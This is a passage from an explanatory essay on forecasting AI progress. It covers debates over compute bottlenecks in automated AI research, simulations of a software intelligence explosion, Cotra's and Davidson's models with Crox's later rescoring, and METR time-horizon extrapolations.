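Davidson responds first that researchers may be able to learn enough from much smaller tests. Second, algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run probably fell. It probably fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI computation. One commenter doubted that this shows much, since a single laboratory could still run 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of its main run, using half as much computation as that run. Davidson said he wasn't confident that the number of near-frontier experiments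 had fallen within laboratories.

Small tests can be misleading. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ho also thinks reasoning training might have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. If many important methods only work in large models, AI researchers would need large training runs to confirm them, however good their ideas were.

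Better researchers could also waste fewer experiments, by fixing bugs before a run starts and stopping hopeless runs early. If researchers now learn nothing from nine in ten experiments, avoiding those would help as much as having ten times the compute. But a laboratory can get this gain only once. After that, it would need more compute to go faster, and each further discovery would probably take more experiments.

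Davidson's last argument, which he roughly ranks as most important, is that AI researchers might not need compute-heavy experiments at all if they can improve models in other ways, such as collecting better data or writing better software around an existing model. The bottleneck argument requires a shortage of computation to limit every such route, since one good route would be enough for progress to accelerate.

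In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt added a historical argument that computation and labour are not strong complements. The computation available for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, while labour at the frontier has grown by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, the shortage of labour would by now have made extra computation nearly worthless, and laboratories would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on it. Instead, that share has grown. Davidson found this convincing against the simple CES model, but less so against the frontier version, because the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown nearly as much.

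Greenblatt also imagined a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. Such a company would surely progress much more slowly. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of faster and better researchers stopped exactly at the level of today's staff. Davidson considers this perhaps the best objection to the frontier version. Someone who believes in the bottleneck could answer that today's laboratories are short of compute, while the slow company would have more than it could use.

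Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. One of his reasons is that some algorithmic gains depend on larger training runs, which would limit progress even if experiments needed no compute. Ho's estimate falls within Davidson's range, so they disagree less than one would expect from their arguments.

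### A simulation of full automation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated what might happen after AI took over all AI research. In their scenario, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. Hardware stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. They set ρ to 0, so a lack of experiments doesn't cap the speed of progress.

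They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research labour | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude before software reaches its limit | 6 | 11 | 16 |

"Software" here means every source of progress except computation, including data and post-training. Davidson and Houlden get their median returns by adjusting the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, much as Forethought's earlier analysis did.

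The distance to the limit is even more of a guess. They estimate that AI's learning efficiency would have to improve by two to six orders of magnitude to match a person's over a lifetime, and that it could then improve by another four to ten.

| Progress at recent rates | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

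They round the one-year results to 60% and 20%. A "year" means a year of overall AI progress. They assume that half of recent progress came from software, so three years of overall progress without new hardware takes six years' worth of software progress.

Feedback barely changes the one-year results, because the loop speeds up some simulation runs and fades in others, and these effects nearly cancel out. Without feedback, an initial speed-up of more than 6 times, held for a year, is enough for three years of progress, and a speed-up of more than 20 times is enough for ten. The estimated chances of initial speed-ups that large are 60% and 17%. Feedback matters more over four months, when 41% of runs produce three years of progress with it, compared with only about 21% from the initial speed alone.

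Setting ρ to 0 also has a large effect on whether progress keeps speeding up. After allowing for duplicated work, 900 times as much labour is worth about 231 times as much in their median case, and progress becomes 15 times as fast. With ρ = −0.2, it becomes 7.5 times as fast, close to their deliberately cautious median of 8. But adding more labour also becomes half as valuable, which lowers the returns from 1.2 to 0.6. Progress would jump and then slow down, whereas in their median run it speeds up for a while before slowing. A mild bottleneck could therefore leave the first jump mostly intact and still prevent further acceleration.

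Davidson and Houlden tested two other changes. When the laboratory had to retrain its models from scratch, and to do so faster as progress sped up, the results hardly changed. When AI gradually sped up research for five years before full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, but they also used higher returns and a more distant limit for that test.

### Loops through hardware and investment

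Companies would probably keep buying chips if algorithmic progress sped up, and AI might help design better ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

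In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors led to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough. That condition is demanding, and no real economy can grow without limit, so the simulation is more useful for showing how feedback loops can reinforce each other than for predicting a date.

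Cunningham and colleagues show that feedback loops through money add to the feedback loop through algorithms, and that the total has to exceed 1. With their original values, the algorithm loop contributes 0.56, so the money loops would have to contribute more than 0.44. Buying more training compute could add that much if each extra ECI point raised a laboratory's budget by about 7%. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly threefold a year, which would be about enough if better models caused all of the growth.

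That is a generous assumption. Laboratories get much of their money from investors, whose expectations can change quickly. The calculation also assumes that companies can buy more chips without raising prices, which would be difficult if they all tried at once. Power plants and chip factories take years to build, so this loop would be much slower than one that runs on existing machines. Local opposition can slow it further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

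The feedback loop through the whole economy looks weak so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years.

### Short-lived or narrow acceleration

Progress could also pass the test for a while and then stop accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think it is likely, because AI will help with some parts of model training much more than others.

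Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Making that part ten times more efficient reduces the total computation by a factor of 1.8. Making it a hundred times more efficient reduces the total by a factor of 1.98, and no further improvement can take that factor past 2. Early progress would look impressive, but it would stall unless AI also learned to improve the other part.

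Some kinds of algorithmic progress also have natural limits. If a piece of code uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking its results takes little compute, such as making models faster to run, and less where checking takes a lot, such as designing new network architectures. A spurt of progress in making models faster to run would be little evidence that AI can produce another invention like the Transformer.

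An acceleration could also last but remain narrow. AI might become extremely good at optimising code and training methods while improving much more slowly at most other work, because the loop can continue as long as the abilities that help AI research improve. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Even a narrow acceleration would probably extend to other fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and software, so its effects could still be large.

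In the discussion of Davidson's post, a commenter explained why other skills might lag behind. A system can practise writing fast code millions of times on a computer, but to become a good chemist it needs results from real experiments. Faster progress in software might therefore produce systems that think very fast and learn well, but start out as novices wherever data is scarce.

Davidson agreed that AI would be weakest where it had least experience, but he did not expect a long delay. He thought many copies could gather experience at the same time and share it, collecting more in a year than a human expert does in a lifetime. The commenter replied that good judgement at the edge of a field comes from working on its newest experiments and goes out of date as the field advances, so the quantity of data was not the problem. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow acceleration could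 become broad if a system built to improve benchmark scores discovered a much more sample-efficient way to learn.

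## How do forecasts handle a change in the rate of progress?

In her 2020 forecast, Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve at a constant rate until they reached a ceiling. The rate she assumed was much too low. Early forecasters expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown about 10.7-fold a year. Later forecasters have modelled how AI speeds up research, extrapolated from only the last few years, or assumed that each doubling of ability will come sooner than the one before. These choices can move a forecast date by years, and there is too little data to show which is best.

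### What a change of rate does to the date

If the largest training run used a millionth of the effective compute that some AI system requires, developers would close that gap in 10.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, or in 5.8 years at 10.7-fold annual growth.

If effective compute starts out growing 10.7-fold a year, and after two years the algorithmic part of that growth rises from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, the forecast has two stages. Effective compute grows 114-fold in the first two years, which leaves a further 8,700-fold increase still needed. It then grows 32-fold a year and covers that in 2.6 years, for a total of 4.6 years.

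| Growth in effective compute | Years to close a millionfold gap | Years to close a trillionfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| 10.7-fold, then 32-fold from year two | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| 10.7-fold, but 32-fold in years three and four only | 4.9 | 10.7 |

Going from 3-fold to 9-fold doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, because one year at the new rate brings as much as two at the old one. Yet for the millionfold gap, this saves only 1.2 years, while getting the starting rate right changes the answer by five. It also hardly matters whether the faster progress lasts. Acceleration matters more when the target is far away, and Cotra's forecast had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

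### Cotra's fixed rates and ceilings

According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's model gave a probability of about 8% that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Her announcement of the report, *Draft report on AI timelines*, described its numbers as "very much in flux". *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that she moved her median to 2040 in August 2022.

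Her rate of algorithmic progress depended on how much compute she thought transformative AI would need. The lifetime anchor had the slowest schedule, with a halving every 3.5 years. She used these for the other five hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Largest total reduction | Years to the ceiling | Years to the ceiling at 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
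| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold | 20 | 4 |
| As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 30 | 6 |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 20 | 6 |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 27 | 8 |
| All the computation of animal evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 33 | 10 |

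The last two columns divide the ceiling by the rate. Cotra's own curves flattened gradually, so they would take longer to reach the ceiling. According to a passage Hadshar quotes, she reasoned that if transformative AI already needed little compute, further reductions would be harder to find.

Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress matter as much as the rates. If a forecaster raised the rate to 3-fold a year but kept the ceilings, progress in the forecast would stop between 2024 and 2030. To use the faster rate for longer, the forecaster would also have to argue that there is more room for improvement than Cotra allowed.

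Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She cited Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition and their finding that the time needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for 21 years. Paul Christiano told her that Katja Grace's older study of six fields was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

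Cotra slowed these rates down partly because researchers can't work directly on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, as they can on a benchmark. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement, so an advance in one of them would not halve the total computation required. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment, and expected some readers to adjust in the other direction.

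She treated breakthroughs separately, defining them as advances that take a transformative model from impossible, or astronomically difficult, to broadly feasible. A halving time can't describe such a change. Breakthroughs would matter most if all six hypotheses were far too low, a case to which she had assigned 10% probability.

Her model also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025. Together with her algorithmic rates, these assumptions imply that effective compute would grow only about 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year after 2025.

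Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for quantities like algorithmic progress, instead of probability distributions that change over time. In the millionfold example, if physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve between 1.5-fold and 6-fold a year, the wait is between 4.5 and 8.2 years. A forecaster who enters only the middle value of 3 gets 5.8 years, with no indication of that range.

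An error in the growth rate moves Cotra's predicted date in the same direction under every hypothesis about the compute requirement, so her extremely wide distribution over that requirement did not correct for it. Alexander notes that her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

### Davidson's model of research feedback

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model (2023) kept Cotra's basic framework but calculated the rate of progress instead of fixing it in advance. It works as a loop:

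1. Spending, chips and algorithms determine the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020.
3. AI does that share of the research on chips and algorithms, alongside people.
4. The research raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

Davidson also assumes that investors will "wake up" to AI's potential and spend much more once it can do about 6% of all economic tasks, or 20% of AI research tasks.

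In Davidson's central case, an AI system that can do every task needs 10^36 FLOP with the methods of 2022, and one that can do 20% of tasks needs a ten-thousandth of that. He chose this gap by weighing seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. At the model's starting growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would take ten years to grow ten-thousandfold. Davidson expected it to take about three years, according to Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, which would require average growth of about 22-fold a year.

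Most of the acceleration comes late, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. Under Amdahl's law, automating 20% of research would make it 1.25 times as fast. Automating 50% would make it twice as fast, 80% five times, and 95% twenty times. Davidson's equations are less strict but behave similarly.

Counterintuitively, if the requirement for full automation stays fixed, narrowing the gap makes full automation arrive later in the model. AI then starts to help with research closer to full automation, so people do more of the work alone.

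Adding the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The feedback therefore matters a good deal in a long forecast, but it doesn't explain why Cotra's model was too slow between 2020 and 2025, when AI was contributing little to research.

Davidson's model leaves out the time it takes to train and deploy each new system, so improvements feed back into research too quickly. Like Cotra's model, it multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency, so it can represent faster progress but not a new scaling regime.

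### Scoring the early forecasts

In 2025, John Crox compared the assumptions in these models with Epoch AI's estimates of what had happened since. Alexander summarises the comparison, which also applies to Cotra's forecast:

| Yearly growth | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

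The 2.8 is not in Alexander's summary but follows from the other two expected figures. The expected growth in effective compute and the observed growth in physical compute both happen to be 3.6.

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, but both ignored that developers were running training jobs for longer.

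About two-thirds of the error in Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress came from her starting evidence, a 16-month halving time, which is only 1.7-fold a year. The other third came from her decision to forecast a slower rate than that. Alexander argues that the starting figure was too low because matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left, while progress at the frontier was faster. That may be part of the reason, but the choice of method also mattered, since Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical model gave 2.5-fold a year for the same image test.

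The "observed" 3-fold is an estimate. Ho and colleagues' interval for language models was 1.8- to 6.3-fold, which would put the growth of effective compute at 6.5- to 23-fold a year. Even 6.5-fold is well above what the early forecasts expected.

Crox then made two changes to the inputs of Davidson's model, which had forecast full automation of the economy in about 2040. He updated the growth rates, which alone moved the date to late 2034. He also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP and alone moved the date to 2032. Together, the two changes gave late 2028 in the model's main run, and Crox's average over several scenarios was 2030. Alexander attributes the shift to the corrected growth rates, though they explain only part of it, and suggests that correcting algorithmic progress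 alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones.

The second change is much more debatable, because nobody has a good way to measure what share of research tasks AI can do. So the early forecasts clearly had the wrong growth rates, but it is less clear that better rates alone would have given a date around 2030. That date is also untested, since transformative AI has not arrived.

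Crox also had to decide why algorithms were improving 3-fold a year. He kept Davidson's returns to research at 1.25 and assumed that research inputs were growing 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3. He could instead have kept the original 18% yearly growth in inputs and raised the returns to 6.6. Both choices fit the past rate, but with returns of 6.6, progress would accelerate enormously once AI added to the research effort. A model can therefore match the historical trend and still be badly wrong about acceleration.

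Other forecasters also made large errors. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Their forecasts for image recognition implied a halving time of 1.6 years. That was shorter than the 2 to 3.5 years Cotra had assumed, but about twice Epoch AI's end-of-2022 estimate of 0.75 years.

The superforecasters were much more pessimistic about spending. Their median forecast was that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, and that spending would then double only every 8.4 years. By 2023, a training run had already cost more than $35 million. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, even though they forecast faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. The tournament asked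 about image recognition rather than transformative AI, so the halving times are only loosely comparable.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, remembers putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of around 2030. A critic replied that if the same framework can give 2030 or 2050, people probably start with a date they find plausible and look for inputs that produce it. Kokotajlo said working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions.

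### Extrapolating only the recent years

A simpler approach is to ignore causes and extend the latest part of a trend. The forecast then depends heavily on where that part begins. In METR's January 2026 analysis of time horizons, the doubling time was roughly 200 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The last column shows how long it would take to go from 16-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, which is about a working year.

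| Models included | Doubling time | Yearly growth | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 200 days | 3.5-fold | 3.8 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2.5 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.7 years |

The three measurements are not independent, because each shorter period is part of the longer ones. A forecaster who uses the last row assumes that whatever made progress faster after 2024 will continue, while one who uses the first row assumes that it will fade.

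Epoch AI found a similar change in the ECI. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, an increase of about 90% in the rate. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, these rates imply a doubling every 230 days before the break and every 120 days after it, close to METR's figures. This agreement makes it less likely that a flaw in one of the measures caused the apparent speed-up, although both cover many of the same models.

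Neither trend measures algorithmic progress separately from growth in compute. If a tenfold gain in effective compute added 15 points, as Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply, the 8 points a year before April 2024 would correspond to only 3.4-fold annual growth in effective compute. Physical compute alone grew faster than that, so this would mean algorithms contributed nothing, when they were clearly improving. The conversion evidently does not hold for the whole period, so we can't use the break in the index to calculate how much algorithmic progress sped up.

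### A break, noise or a new source of gains?

A rate of progress measured from a few record-setting models can easily be misleading. Suppose the true rate is 8 points a year, and the record models scatter around the trend by about 3 points. With five models evenly spaced over two years, the measured rate has a standard error of 1.9 points a year. If the same five models appear within one year, the standard error is 3.8, and the measured rate could be from almost zero to 15.

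Searching for the date of a break makes a false finding more likely. An analyst who tries a break in every month and reports the best fit will often find a break in data that came from a steady trend. Analysts usually correct for this by requiring a larger improvement in fit than they would for a date chosen in advance.

Even if the break in the trend is real, the faster rate might not last. Epoch AI's 2025 impact report (2026) links the faster benchmark gains to reasoning models. Suppose reasoning gave a one-time tenfold gain in efficiency, spread over two years, while older methods kept improving 3-fold a year. Measured progress would be about 9.5-fold a year for those two years and then fall back to 3-fold. During those two years, it would look the same as a permanent acceleration to 9.5-fold.

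Alexander doubts that the move to longer reasoning contributed much to Cotra's error, because it affected time horizons, which she did not forecast directly. The only other change in trend he found in the history of AI came before her forecast, when the size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010.

Researchers can distinguish these explanations better once a technique has been in general use for some time. If progress slows when every leading model already has it, the technique probably gave a one-time gain. Epoch AI's data to September 2026 show the index rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. That rate is higher than before, and so far it has not clearly risen or fallen. But developers are still spending more on reasoning models, so the gain may not have run out yet.

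### What if compute growth slows?

Progress can also slow down. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker observe that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its models both grew at steady exponential rates from 2018 to 2025. In their model, ability depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, so the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

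For example, suppose compute grows fourfold a year and the time horizon doubles every seven months. If compute growth fell to twofold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon would double only every 14 months. A forecaster who kept algorithmic progress fixed at threefold a year would expect it to double every 9.7 months. The slowdown is larger in the model because less compute also means fewer experiments and slower algorithmic progress.

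The historical evidence for this is weak, because growth in research staff or funding might explain both trends. Whitfill and his co-authors also had to guess which chips OpenAI used, how fully it used them and what it paid. In their model, AI labour can do little to replace experiments, but how far it can do so is the main point in dispute about self-sustaining acceleration.

Crox allowed for a milder slowdown in his central scenario. He expected compute growth to fall from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year by the early 2030s, because data centres would otherwise cost close to a trillion dollars. He also expected algorithmic progress to fall from 3-fold to 2.25-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow 5.6-fold a year instead of 12-fold, until AI took over enough of the research to speed it up again.

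### Forecasts that assume acceleration

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, allows time horizons to grow faster than exponentially even before AI automates any research, because each doubling may need less additional effective compute than the last. For example, someone who can plan a six-month project may need to learn few new skills to plan a year-long one. In the original model, one of the project's forecasters gave this faster growth a 45% probability.

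This assumption has a large effect on the date. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is then

4 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

| Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 35 months |
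| Unlimited | never | 40 months |

With shrinking doubling times, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon can make sense on METR's measure, because a system that can do any task a person can do, however long, has no maximum horizon. But shrinking doubling times make the forecast insensitive to evidence about current ability. If today's models were a thousand times less capable than we think, they would need ten more doublings, yet in the last column, going from 10 doublings to 20 delays the date by only nine months. The forecast date therefore depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve, which is the hardest part to check.

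The time horizon AI would need to begin serious self-improvement is also uncertain. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the AI Futures team guessed it was between a few weeks and a few months, though the equivalent on METR's scale might be quite different.

In an April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. This is longer than the 89 days, or about three months, in METR's analysis of models since 2024, but shorter than the long-run average. If ten doublings were needed, they would take 40 to 45 months at this constant rate. The forecasters therefore get a much earlier date only if they assume that doubling times will shrink or that AI will help with research.

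### Counting AI's help twice

Recent trends already include some help from AI, since researchers have used AI coding tools for several years. A forecaster who extends a recent trend and then adds a speed-up from AI will count that help twice.

Suppose algorithms now improve 3-fold a year, and AI tools already make progress 1.3 times as fast as it would be without them. Without AI, the rate would be 3^(1/1.3), or about 2.3-fold a year. If better tools later make progress twice as fast as it would be without AI, the new rate is 2.3 squared, or about 5.4-fold. Squaring the current rate gives 9-fold, which is too high because the current rate already includes the 1.3-times speed-up. The correct exponent for the current rate is the future speed-up divided by the present one, here 2/1.3, or about 1.5.

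The same mistake is harder to notice in a model with shrinking doubling times. If AI tools caused part of the faster growth since 2024, a curve fitted to those years already includes some of the research feedback. Adding a separate feedback loop would then count that part twice. The AI Futures Project treats the two as separate effects, but the historical data do not show how much each contributed to the recent speedup.

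A trend also reflects growth in staff and computers, which may not continue. Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration avoids both problems because it holds human labour and hardware fixed.

### How likely do forecasters think a speed-up is?

In a small 2025 pilot study by METR, experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. In the millionfold example, faster algorithms made total progress only about 1.5 times as fast. If all progress instead became three times as fast after two years, developers would close the gap in that example in 3.3 years.

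Davidson and Houlden gave a 60% probability to three years of progress within one year, but their estimate assumes that AI has already taken over all AI research. People in the pilot also had to consider whether that would happen by 2029, so their probabilities are not directly comparable with the 60%. Someone who agreed with Davidson and Houlden could still give 20% if she thought there was a one-in-three chance of full automation in time and little chance of such a speed-up without it.

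The superforecasters' lower figure may reflect a general expectation that trends change slowly. That expectation is usually right, but it led forecasters in the 2022 tournament to badly underestimate spending on AI. The experts may have the opposite bias, since people who work on AI could overestimate how much their tools help them, as the developers in METR's first trial did.
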